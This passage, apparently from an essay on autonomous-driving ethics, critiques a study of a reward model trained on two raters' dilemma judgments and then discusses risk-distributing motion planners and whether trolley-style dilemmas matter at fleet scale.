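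They conclude that the software accurately learned a human preference for self-sacrifice. They believe human feedback teaches ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

The details support this conclusion only weakly. The software trained on feedback never swerved left, although swerving left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. Mbrice and colleagues explain the errors partly by people's reluctance to cause harm through action, but that should have discouraged swerving right as much as swerving left. Self-sacrifice is also a puzzling explanation. The codebook counts only pedestrians, so swerving into a wall to spare them would normally be correct.

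A faulty reward model would explain the missing left turns more simply. Mbrice and colleagues say the model overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it learned those preferences faithfully. They tried to rule out technical failure with a "Kantian" version, which learned its task reliably. But the correct answer in that task was always to maintain course, so this version never had to distinguish left from right. They don't report how often the software agreed with its raters in new scenarios, which would be the most useful check.

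Even a perfect reward model would not have taught the software utilitarianism. Mbrice and colleagues chose two raters with no formal training in ethical theory and asked them which outcome was more ethical, not which one a utilitarian would prefer. If the raters weren't utilitarians, their low agreement with the codebook is to be expected. A designer who wants a machine to follow a particular theory should write that theory into the reward, as the direct version did. If the goal is instead to follow people's judgments, the designer should measure success against those judgments and collect them from far more than two people, because judgments of robots vary so much between studies. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their finding applies only to these two raters.

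### Are dilemmas too rare to matter?

A common objection to studies like this one is that drivers almost never face a choice between two groups of victims. A car that can still choose whom to hit can usually brake instead, so engineers would save more people by improving brakes and sensors.

The Munich group accepts much of this. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), Geisslinger and four colleagues argued for moving from the trolley problem to an "ethics of risk", and an EU expert group had already described dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. But the IEAI, the Munich AI ethics institute that worked on the planner, points out that ordinary driving distributes risk too, because when a car brakes and how much distance it keeps determine who is exposed to more danger.

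Each such decision matters very little, but a fleet makes it many times. If a slightly different lane position raised a cyclist's chance of being hit by 1 in 10 million each time a car overtook, a billion overtakings would cause about 100 extra collisions, though no driver or passenger would have noticed a dilemma.

People also seem to have views on these small choices. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes a study in which respondents set a car's distance from the vehicles on either side. Staying in the middle of the lane gave the lowest chance of an accident, but respondents also considered how many people a collision would kill, weighing probability by severity as the planner does.

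This reply answers the objection for the risk planners but not for the Ethical Decision Head, which operates only when a collision is unavoidable. Geisslinger's results partly support the reply. He found that the selfish and combined planners usually chose paths so similar that an observer would hardly notice the difference, yet the harm to cyclists and pedestrians differed by more than half over 2,000 scenarios. Many of those scenarios were deliberately dangerous, so the difference in harm could be much smaller in everyday traffic. Measuring it there would require either an enormous number of kilometres of driving or a trustworthy estimate of risk, and the planner's estimate still leaves out errors in detecting and locating other road users.
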